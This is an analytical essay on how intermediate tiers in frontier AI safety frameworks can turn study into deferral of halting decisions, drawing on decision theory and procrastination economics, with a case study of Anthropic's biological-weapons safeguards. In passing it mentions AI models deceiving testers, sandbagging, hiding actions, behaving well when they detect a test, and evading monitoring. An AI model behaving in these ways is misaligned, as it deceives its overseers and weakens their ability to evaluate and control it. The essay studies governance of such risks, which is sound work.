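# How middle tiers in AI risk frameworks can delay decisive action

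## Graded responses to AI risk and the purpose of a middle tier

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that set out what each company will do if one of its models turns out to be dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed the idea as "responsible scaling policies". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Most of these companies describe levels of dangerous ability, test their models against them, and commit to stronger precautions when a model reaches one.

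OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Such harm could come from people who misuse a model, for instance to make a pathogen, or from the model itself, if it acts against its developers' intentions.

Each level, or tier, in a graded system has an entry condition, called a trigger or threshold, and a response that the company must make once a model or a finding meets that condition. Most triggers in these frameworks are capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, whether or not it has yet harmed anyone. OpenAI's reason is that some of the harms would be new, so waiting for a first case would mean acting too late. The response may be a safeguard, which lowers the risk while the model stays in development or use, such as training it to refuse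 certain requests, monitoring what it does, or protecting its files from theft. Or it may be decisive action, which means halting training, withholding a release or withdrawing a model. A middle tier is any level between no special response and decisive action.

Evidence of misalignment fits this scheme less easily than evidence of capability does. It consists of observations, such as deception in tests, suggesting that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing such observations under a standing procedure, and OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. A capability test can show that a model is able to do something, but misalignment concerns what a model tends to do, including when nobody is testing it. People can easily disagree about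 what a handful of odd episodes shows about a model's tendencies.

### Why a single alarm is awkward

The simplest framework would have a single alarm threshold, and work would stop whenever test results crossed it. The threshold is hard to set because a high one would miss real danger, while a low one would halt a good deal of harmless work, and people will want it raised after several needless halts.

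Better tests would ease the problem, but current ones can understate or overstate a model's abilities. OpenAI treats any one attempt to draw out those abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find better techniques. It also notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has.

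The main argument for graded responses is that they let a company respond to weak evidence with measures that sacrifice little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that continuing work on a dangerous model will do 1,000 units of harm, and that halting loses 100 units in time and benefits whether or not the model is dangerous. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, continuing has an expected loss of 1,000*p*, so halting is better once *p* passes 10%. Safeguards that lose 5 units and prevent half of the harm have an expected loss of 5 + 500*p*, which is better than continuing once *p* passes 1% and better than halting until *p* reaches 19%. Between 1% and 10%, a company that could only continue or halt would have continued without safeguards, so adding the middle response reduces its expected loss.

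At probabilities between 10% and 19%, the same company would have halted without the middle tier but now continues with safeguards. On these numbers, continuing is the right choice, but only because the safeguards prevent half of the harm. If they prevent only a fifth, their expected cost is 5 + 800*p*, and halting becomes the better choice at about 12%. A company that overrates its safeguards will therefore continue in some cases where it should halt.

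Watching alone prevents none of the harm, so its expected cost is 5 + 1,000*p*, which is worse than carrying on, whatever the value of *p*. It is worthwhile only if the company learns something that changes what it does next.

### Three kinds of middle tier

The lightest obligation is to monitor a capability or do research on it. It applies when a capability looks worrying but nobody can yet measure it well, or when a test result is ambiguous and the company wants more evidence before deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company can continue with its release plans in the meantime unless another rule prevents it.

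A company makes a precautionary designation when it places a model in a higher tier because it cannot rule out a danger, even though it has not shown that the danger is present. OpenAI reports in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has done this "even in the absence of direct evidence". It did so in August 2026, for example, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability in its forthcoming Astra model. This shifts the burden of proof, because doubt moves a model up a tier instead of leaving it where it is, as it would under an ordinary trigger.

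A company can also take on some of a higher tier's duties without placing the model in that tier. Anthropic did this in February 2026, according to the public log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026). The policy then required a written case about the risks of misalignment, and how Anthropic had reduced them, for any model past the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is roughly the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

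The most demanding kind of middle tier requires extra safeguards while work continues. The company accepts that the model is dangerous in some respect and commits to making it safe enough to use. Most of the frameworks' detailed rules, and most of the engineering, concern this kind of tier.

### The tiers at OpenAI

OpenAI closely tracks three areas of risk, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI's ability to speed up AI research). To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. Areas that don't meet the criteria but still worry the company become Research Categories.

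| Tier | Condition for entering it | What OpenAI then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Research Category | The capability could contribute to severe harm, but OpenAI cannot yet measure it rigorously, or it does harm only by weakening other safeguards | Develop threat models and better tests, share summaries where feasible, review the findings periodically |
| High | The model significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a person with basic training to make a known biological threat | Apply security controls during development; have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release |
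| Critical | The model opens a new route to severe harm, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Have sufficient safeguards during development, whatever the release plans; halt further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards at this level must achieve |

The requirements at High vary by subject. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model at large scale inside the company. For self-improvement, the only specific requirement is security controls, even though the threshold is a model whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

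In practice, Critical can also work as a middle tier. It contains the framework's only explicit instruction to halt, but the halt lasts only until OpenAI has set a standard for safeguards. After that, a Critical model can proceed much as a High one does. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

Evidence of misalignment falls mostly under OpenAI's five Research Categories, which are acting alone over long periods, sandbagging (performing differently in tests than in real use), copying itself and surviving without human help, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Deception and sabotage of oversight count as undermining safeguards. Deceiving testers does not by itself make a model High or Critical. OpenAI's listed response to such behavior applies only if the model has already reached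 High or Critical in a Tracked Category. The argument for the model's safeguards must then hold up against that behavior. For sandbagging, OpenAI would look for a way of testing that overcomes it, or else assume a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability. For self-copying, the listed response is to make it a Tracked Category.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to a scale for misalignment itself, with three tiers for loss of control. A model in the lowest tier deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations, while one in the middle tier can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring. In the highest tier, monitoring could not reliably detect the model's escape from human control or rule it out. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks tied to self-improvement. The tiers describe abilities more than inclinations, and none has its own response. Under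 a general rule that covers all three, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures reduce that risk.

The decisions pass through three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads the test results and can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or laboratory studies. When the group later reviews the safeguards, it can recommend release, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The group can therefore ask for more study at either stage. It tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

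OpenAI is revising this structure. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework, with safeguards that cover training as well as release. A month later, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The old labels remain in use for now. OpenAI's safety report for its November models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), still assesses them against High and Critical. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both models rate Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. These ratings mean that evidence of deception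 has to count in the argument for the models' safeguards.

### The tiers at Anthropic

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to move up to the next standard of security, deployment safeguards, or both. ASL-3, for instance, called for layered defenses against misuse: access controls, automatic filters on requests and answers, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly found ways around the filters. A model at a middle level could stay in use as long as that level's safeguards were in place.

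Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and shifted its emphasis to two kinds of published document: Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all its deployed models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed goals for its safety work. The policy still includes capability thresholds. The one for AI research concerns AI that doubles the pace of progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate take one. Anthropic has since specified that this means progress in AI capabilities overall, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Anthropic revised another threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, in version 3.3 of the policy in May 2026.

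The middle of this system largely requires Anthropic to estimate the risk, explain the estimate and expose it to criticism. This can be more informative than a label, because readers of a Risk Report can see how large the company thinks a danger is and why. But it also leaves the response less automatic. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require a pause, but this freedom commits the company to less than a duty to pause would.

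Anthropic makes the determinations. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects part of its board, provides an outside check. Since version 3.2, the Trust has had powers to examine Anthropic's judgments after Anthropic has made them. It can request external review of a Risk Report, it must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

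### The tiers at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company takes further precautions. Its distinctive feature is the "early warning evaluations" that Google DeepMind (2024) described in its first account of the framework. These signal that a model is approaching a critical level, and the company planned to run them often enough to have notice before the model got there.

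The alert creates the middle tier. When a model triggers it, Google DeepMind applies a mitigation plan aimed mainly at preventing theft of the model and misuse of the dangerous ability. According to the 2024 account, the plan should reflect the overall balance of benefits and risks and the model's intended uses, so the response to an alert depends on judgment. Google DeepMind (2025) later reported that it also applies precautions before a model reaches a critical level, as part of ordinary development, and that its assessments end in an explicit determination of whether the risk is acceptable.

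The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added Tracked Capability Levels in some risk areas, alongside the critical levels. It also merged misalignment and machine-learning research into a single risk area, according to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company terms, says an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly. The outside analysis is positive about the tracked levels but describes the new governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

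### A help to the decision, or a substitute for it

All three companies thus judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Their staff know the models best and can act fastest, but the people who choose between a middle tier and a halt also work for the organization that a halt would hurt. A middle tier appeals to them partly because it lets the company respond to weak evidence that it would otherwise ignore, which is a good reason to have one. It also appeals to them for a bad reason, which is that the company can use it to treat strong evidence as though it were weak.

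A middle tier can help a company decide whether to release a model, restrict it or stop, but it can also take the place of that decision. The two cases can look the same from outside for a long time. In both, there is a finding, a team working on it, perhaps a published report, and a model that remains in development or in use. The difference is whether any result of the team's work would lead the company to decide.

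## When further study is justified and when it is deferral

A finding is in a holding zone when it stays in a middle tier even though waiting no longer improves the decision about it. The term applies to a finding at a particular time, so the same tier can be a holding zone for one finding and a sensible place for another. It does not imply that the model is dangerous or safe. Some of these findings call for a halt, while others are minor and only need somebody to close them.

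Waiting for a study is patience rather than deferral if some possible result would change what the company does, the result will arrive while the company can still act on it, and the value of having it outweighs the downsides of waiting.

A study that could change the decision may still take so long that a newer model has replaced the one being studied. Anthropic had this problem with a laboratory trial in biology. Even an informative and timely study may not be worth the wait, because a dangerous model may do harm in the meantime.

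All three conditions concern future results. A team that has studied a finding for a year has no reason to continue for another month unless that month is likely to produce something the company would act on.

### A worked example

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that evaluators catch a model hiding some of its actions, and the company estimates a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Pausing means a loss of 10 units whether or not the model is dangerous. Continuing means a loss of 100 units if it is dangerous and none if it is safe. The average loss from continuing is therefore 20 units, twice the loss from pausing, so a company that had to choose today should pause.

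Suppose the company could first run a test that is right 80% of the time, for dangerous and safe models alike. Imagine 100 models with the same record as this one, 20 of them dangerous. The test gives an alarming result for 16 of the dangerous models and, wrongly, for 16 of the 80 safe ones. After an alarming result, the chance of danger is 50%, so the company should pause. The other 68 models get a reassuring result, and only 4 of them are dangerous. That chance, about 6%, is low enough that continuing is the better choice.

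With the test, the company pauses in 32% of cases, at a loss of 10, and continues with a dangerous model in 4% of cases, at a loss of 100. Its expected loss is 3.2 + 4 = 7.2. Without the test, its lowest possible expected loss was 10, so the test reduces expected loss by 2.8. Decision theorists call this reduction the value of information.

If the model stays in use during the test, it may do harm before the result arrives. Suppose a dangerous model does 5 units of harm a month. With a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, the expected harm is 1 unit a month. The company is then better off pausing at once if the test will take longer than 2.8 months.

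A test that is right only 60% of the time has no value here because its evidence is too weak to change the decision. An alarming result raises the chance of danger to 27%, and a reassuring one lowers it to 14%. Both are above the 10% threshold at which pausing becomes the better choice, so the company should pause whatever the result.

| How often the test is right | Chance of danger after a reassuring result | Value of the test | Longest justified wait, at 1 a month |
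|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 0 | None |
| 70% | 9.7% | 0.2 | About 6 days |
| 80% | 5.9% | 2.8 | 2.8 months |
| 90% | 2.7% | 5.4 | 5.4 months |
| 100% | 0% | 8 | 8 months |

Even a perfect test of this model is worth only 8, so no study could justify leaving it in use for more than eight months.

Real companies don't know these numbers, and the accuracy of a test for misalignment is especially hard to establish. In this example the company would pause if it had no test, so testing is useful only if it might give a reassuring result that the company can believe. Such a result is harder to believe if the model behaves well when it detects a test. Suppose the test still clears 80% of safe models but catches only half of the dangerous ones. The chance of danger after a reassuring result is then 13.5%, so the company would still pause and the test is worthless.

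### Wald's sequential test

A company can usually run more than one test, and after each result it can either decide or look for more evidence. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding between 2 Courses of Action*, the statistician Abraham Wald (1945) gave investigators a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. Manufacturers first used the method in quality control.

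The investigator first chooses an acceptable rate for each kind of mistake. After every observation, the investigator calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be if the model were dangerous than if it were safe. The investigator acts as if the model were dangerous if the ratio rises above an upper limit, acts as if it were safe if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. If the acceptable rate is 5% for both kinds of mistake, the upper limit is about 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, and the lower limit is about 1/19. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

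The region between the limits is a mathematical middle tier. It has a condition for being in it, a required response (take one more observation) and an exit on each side. The investigator sets both exits before anyone knows which one the evidence will lead to.

How long the investigator stays in the region depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. If independent tests are right 80% of the time, results of one kind must outnumber results of the other by three before the ratio passes 19, which takes about five tests on average. At 60% accuracy, the lead must be eight, which takes an average of about 37 tests. At 55%, the lead must be 15, which takes an average of about 136 tests.

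Weak tests can still be useful in combination. In the worked example, three reassuring results from separate 60% tests would bring the chance of danger down to 7%, low enough to continue. But three reassuring results are unlikely, so the expected benefit of the series is only about 0.6. If each test takes a month, the loss from the first month of delay alone is greater than that.

These figures also assume that each test provides independent evidence about the model. Misalignment tests may share a blind spot, for instance if the model recognizes all of them as tests. They would then make the same errors, and the tenth result would add little to the first. An evaluator who treats the results as independent will become overconfident and leave the middle region too early, while an evaluator who accounts for the overlap may never collect enough evidence to leave it.

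Wald's limits stay fixed however long the sampling goes on, which makes sense only if the investigator can take as long as necessary. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu (2007) studied the same kind of choice with a deadline the decision-maker may not know exactly. They found that, for a large class of such deadlines, the best evidence threshold falls steadily as time passes, so someone who may soon lose the chance to choose should accept weaker evidence.

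AI companies face deadlines for deciding whether to withhold a model, even when nobody has written them down. As customers come to depend on the model and its successor enters training, a decision to withhold the original eventually has little effect. A company that ignores these deadlines will keep asking for the same strength of proof until it is too late to act on it.

### Short delays that add up

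The 2.8-month limit in the worked example applies to the remaining wait, because the company's next decision can't change the harm already done. A team that expects its result in two months is right to wait. If the study slips and the result is still two months away when those two months have passed, the same calculation favors waiting again. The company could repeat this for years, and its only error each time would be its forecast of when the study will end.

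Economists have studied a similar pattern in procrastination. George Akerlof once had to mail a box of clothes to a fellow economist, Joseph Stiglitz, and as The New Yorker retells it, he decided every morning for more than eight months to send it the next day. In *Procrastination and Obedience*, Akerlof (1991) modeled such behavior as a series of decisions whose small losses can add up to a large one. In his model, the trouble of acting today seems greater than the same trouble tomorrow because it is more vivid. The delay becomes endless only if the person also fails to foresee that the trouble will feel just as vivid the next day.

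Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin formalized the role of foresight in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). In their example, a person must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the loss from missing one rises from 3 to 5, 8 and finally 13. The person gives any future loss half the weight of a present one.

On the first Saturday, writing the report costs 3 and leaving it for a week seems to cost only 2.5, so the person waits. A week later, writing it costs 5 and waiting seems to cost 4, and the week after that the figures are 8 and 6.5. A naive person, who expects to be more disciplined in future, puts the report off each time and finally writes it at a cost of 13. A sophisticated person is just as impatient but predicts this correctly. On the second Saturday, they see that if they wait now, they will keep waiting until the last Saturday,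 which seems to cost 6.5, so they write the report at a cost of 5.

The naive person still finishes, because the fourth Saturday is a deadline. In *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), O'Donoghue and Rabin removed the deadline and let the person choose among several tasks. They proved that in some circumstances even slight overconfidence about one's future discipline leads to endless delay. They also found that adding an attractive option can stop a person from doing anything.

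To adapt their model, suppose a safety team gives future effort and benefits 90% of the weight of present ones. It can restrict a suspicious model's permissions, which takes 5 units of effort and then brings a benefit of 0.7 a day. Waiting a day seems to save 0.5 units of effort and lose 0.63 of benefit, so the team restricts the permissions immediately. Now suppose the team could instead find and remove the cause of the behavior, which takes 20 units of effort and then brings a benefit of 1 a day. This is the better project over a year, so the team plans to do it instead. But waiting a day seems to save 2 units of effort and lose only 0.9 of benefit, so the team puts the project off every day and leaves the model's permissions unrestricted.

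In this example, the team hopes for a full explanation and so skips a modest measure it would otherwise have taken. The obvious remedy is to restrict the AI model first and then investigate. That option doesn't exist in O'Donoghue and Rabin's basic model, where a person can complete only one task. Companies can usually do both, so a company that does neither cannot blame the difficulty of the investigation.

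High stakes don't reliably prevent delay either. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that people may put off important goals more than trivial ones, because importance makes them choose more ambitious plans. This happens only when people are impatient, overconfident and able to choose among tasks, and even then greater importance sometimes reduces delay. Their further work on long projects showed how people can put effort into starting projects that they never complete. People can likewise put real effort into a study without ever finishing it or reaching a decision.

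### Do companies procrastinate?

These models describe one person's impatience, whereas a company has managers, schedules and written records. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, argues that firms counteract their workers' procrastination with progress reports, frequent check-ins and binding deadlines. If he is right, a company should be less prone to needless delay than the people in it.

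But firms use these tools to complete work they want done. In Laibson's account, competition rewards firms for getting high effort out of their workers, because people choose employers by how well earlier employees fared. That mechanism doesn't reward a company for stopping profitable work promptly. A decision to halt may also lack the deadline and accountable manager that a product launch normally has.

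A group can also become impatient even if none of its members has a problem with self-control. Suppose one director values a benefit a year away at 90% of its present worth and another values it at 50%, and each applies the same rate to every further year. On average, they value a benefit at 70% if it is one year away and 53% if it is two years away. Together they prefer 100 units in two years, worth 53 to them now, to 75 units in one year, worth 52.5. A year later, they can take the 75 immediately or wait another year for the 100, which is now worth 70. They take the 75 and abandon the plan, although neither director has changed their mind.

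In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv proved that when a group maximizes the sum of its members' welfare, any difference in their patience creates such a bias toward the present. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), they proved more generally that a group whose members differ in patience cannot combine their preferences efficiently and consistently over time unless one member decides for everyone. They also had laboratory subjects choose on behalf of others. Three quarters of these subjects favored the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

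Experiments with real groups have produced conflicting results. Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, asked 425 community health workers in Pakistan to divide household visits between two dates a week apart. The workers chose a week in advance and again on the first date. In the second choice, individuals assigned about 9% fewer visits to the first date than they had a week earlier, and randomly formed pairs assigned 13% fewer. A pair's bias toward postponing visits depended mostly on its more impatient member.

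*Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon, 2013) found the opposite with 60 subjects at the University of Rennes. Over three sessions, the subjects chose between smaller sums of money sooner and larger sums later, alone and in groups of five. The groups decided by majority vote after members had told one another how they intended to vote. Subjects were impatient and often inconsistent when they chose alone, but patient and highly consistent in groups.

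The Pakistani experiment is closer to a costly halt in one respect, because it measured how people postpone unpleasant work. Chaudhry and Hussain also argue that choices about money are a poor guide to impatience, partly because subjects may doubt that the experimenter will pay them later. But a company's safety committee is more like the French groups than a pair of strangers, because its members discuss the question before they recommend anything. Neither experiment gave anyone a financial interest in never doing the task, and that interest is the feature of an AI company that matters most here.

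A company with such an interest can delay even if it is unbiased. Suppose it would bear only a quarter of the harm from a dangerous model in the worked example. It would lose 5 on average by continuing and 10 by pausing, so it prefers to continue, although pausing is better for society as a whole. It may keep the finding under study rather than openly decide to continue, because further study is easier to defend in public.

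An outsider who sees only the delay cannot easily tell justified study from deferral. Bisin and Hyndman point out that waiting can be the best strategy when the burden of acting changes over time, and that procrastination means needless, counterproductive delay. The company's own forecasts are a useful clue. *Procrastination and Impatience* notes that some economists reserve the word "procrastination" for unplanned delay that comes from incorrect beliefs. A company with that problem should repeatedly miss the dates it sets for its studies, while one that never meant to decide has no reason to set a date.

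### Irreversible choices

The best-known economic argument for waiting comes from conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a tract of wild land that someone might develop. If the owner preserves it, they can still develop it after learning that development would be better, but they cannot restore the wilderness after developing it and learning that it was worth more. Preserving the land therefore has a value beyond the benefits of the wilderness itself, which economists call quasi-option value, because it leaves the owner free to use later knowledge.

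A company can apply the same reasoning to a model under suspicion. If it withdraws a product, it may lose customers for good, and if it disbands a research program, it may not be able to reassemble the team. On this view, it should learn more before taking such steps. The argument does not depend on the company being timid or greedy, and it can justify a middle tier even when the evidence of danger is fairly strong.

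Michael Hanemann showed a limit to this argument in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). For a simple choice between full development and none, the quasi-option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. If nothing a company might learn would change its decision, the quasi-option value is therefore zero, and the company cannot justify waiting by saying that it is keeping its options open.

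Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, also observes that Arrow and Fisher assumed knowledge would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. A company, however, learns about a model's aims only if somebody investigates them, so it has no reason to wait when nobody is investigating. It may learn some things only by keeping the model in use, because a model can behave differently with real users than in a laboratory. This is a reason to keep a suspect model in some kind of use, though a small, closely monitored trial can often provide much of the same knowledge.

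Continuing can also be irreversible. In Arrow and Fisher's case, leaving the land alone keeps options open, and the counterpart for an AI company is usually to pause. The company can resume a paused training run from saved files, though it loses time. It cannot recall a model whose files it has published or a thief has copied, and it cannot undo deaths from a weapon that the model helped someone build. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that either side of a decision can be irreversible, since investment costs as well as lost benefits may be impossible to recover. The company therefore has to compare what each choice would make permanent, rather than assume that the status quo is the flexible option.

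The company can also suspend the model while studying it. In the worked example, leaving the model in use causes a loss of 1 a month. If a temporary suspension causes a loss of only 0.5 a month, the company should suspend the model during the test, and it can then justify waiting up to 5.6 months for the result.

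## Findings left at "more study"

One open finding rarely shows whether a company is waiting for evidence or avoiding a decision, but the full list of its open findings reveals more. The simplest measure is time in tier, which is how long a finding stays before the company moves it up, moves it down or closes it. Another is the share of open findings that leave the tier each year. A high share is reassuring only if the findings left because of evidence, since they can also leave when the company retires a model or rewrites a threshold.

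An outsider can estimate how long findings stay in the "more study" tier on average without seeing individual files. Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, holds that the average number of items in a stable queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. If a company puts 12 findings a year under study and usually has 30 there, the average finding waits 30 / 12, or 2.5 years. To cut the average to six months at the same arrival rate, the company would have to keep only six under study at a time.

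The law applies only if findings leave about as fast as they arrive. Suppose that 10 arrive each year, and that the safety team settles eight of them in three months each and never settles the other two. The company can truthfully report that its closed findings took three months on average, but that average leaves out the findings still open. After five years there are 10 of these, probably the hardest ones, with an average age of about two and a half years.

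The number of findings that leave "more study" can also mislead. If 12 leave in a year, but seven of them leave because a newer model replaced the old one and two because the company redefined a threshold, then tests settled only three.

Companies should count the time a finding spends at "more study" from the date the question first arose. If a company keeps a separate entry for each model, the count restarts with every release, so a question about its best model can stay open for years even though no entry is more than a few months old.

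### Anthropic and biological weapons

Anthropic has had a question of this kind open since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it was applying its ASL-3 safeguards although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy required the higher standard for any model it could not show to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic promised to continue its evaluations and said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

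The evidence at the time was close to the trigger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%. The second score was 2.53 times the first, and the trigger was 2.8 times. But the margin of error on the 63% was 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could easily have been on either side of the trigger. All the participants also made critical errors, which suggests that even the better plans would have failed.

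By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring 48% on a test of practical virology on which human experts averaged 22%, and it beat the human baseline on all four parts of another laboratory-skills test. Anthropic concluded that its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping somebody do it over several months.

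The planning trial might have been more informative, but Anthropic had not repeated it with Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it reserves these more expensive trials for models below the frontier, whose safeguards can depend on the result. Its most capable models get ASL-3 safeguards anyway. This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but the precautionary designation removed much of the reason to find out whether those safeguards were necessary.

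### The laboratory trial

Anthropic did seek better evidence elsewhere, by supporting what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work. It did not name the trial, but the published study that fits best is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, partly funded that study.

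The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The participants worked alone on tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and researchers use it to deliver genes. Nobody gave the participants protocols or told them which materials to use.

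AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, which was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Other results pointed to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

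The range is wide because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The results were also old when the paper came out in February 2026. The participants had used models from mid-2025, and by publication Anthropic had at least four newer models under ASL-3 safeguards. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

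Because AI models improve quickly, the results of a slow trial stay useful for longer if they are alarming than if they are reassuring. If this trial had shown that mid-2025 models greatly helped novices, the result would still count today, because stronger models presumably help at least as much. A reassuring result is out of date once a stronger model is released. A company that waits for a long trial to show that its models are safe may therefore never get an answer it can use, even if every trial goes well.

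### The "grey zone"

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes the problem as a grey zone that begins when a company can no longer make a good case that a risk is low and ends when it can convince others that the risk is high. He once imagined a single line between the two, but now thinks the gap may be vast and that companies will spend a long time in it. More than nine months after the activation, and despite a well-funded trial, Anthropic had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high.

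Karnofsky argues that if a company halted on its own while in the grey zone, other developers and governments would see a false alarm, and competitors would take advantage of the halt. He therefore opposes committing in advance to pause as soon as a company believes its models are dangerous. The argument depends heavily on how others would react, which nobody has tested. It also makes better evidence more important, because that is one of the few things that would shorten the grey zone.

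Anthropic acknowledges that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to act. But it can reply that it treated the doubt as a reason to apply safeguards and kept them in force throughout. On this view, the delay affected only the scientific answer, and the public was as safe as if Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed on the first day.

That reply is mostly right about Anthropic's public products, but it was wrong about one large group of users. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters were off from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. Outside vendors had vetted the about 50,000 people with access, often poorly. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of suspicious requests.

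When Anthropic searched the old conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its report that month had overlooked these platforms. The argument that a question can safely stay open behind good safeguards depends on somebody continuing to check them, and nobody at Anthropic noticed this gap for eleven months.

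The original question still has no clear answer. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that the company was treating Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic later did the same for Claude Opus 5. This working assumption settles which safeguards the models get, so the middle tier was adequate for that decision. But more than a year of study has added little to help decide whether other companies and governments should act.

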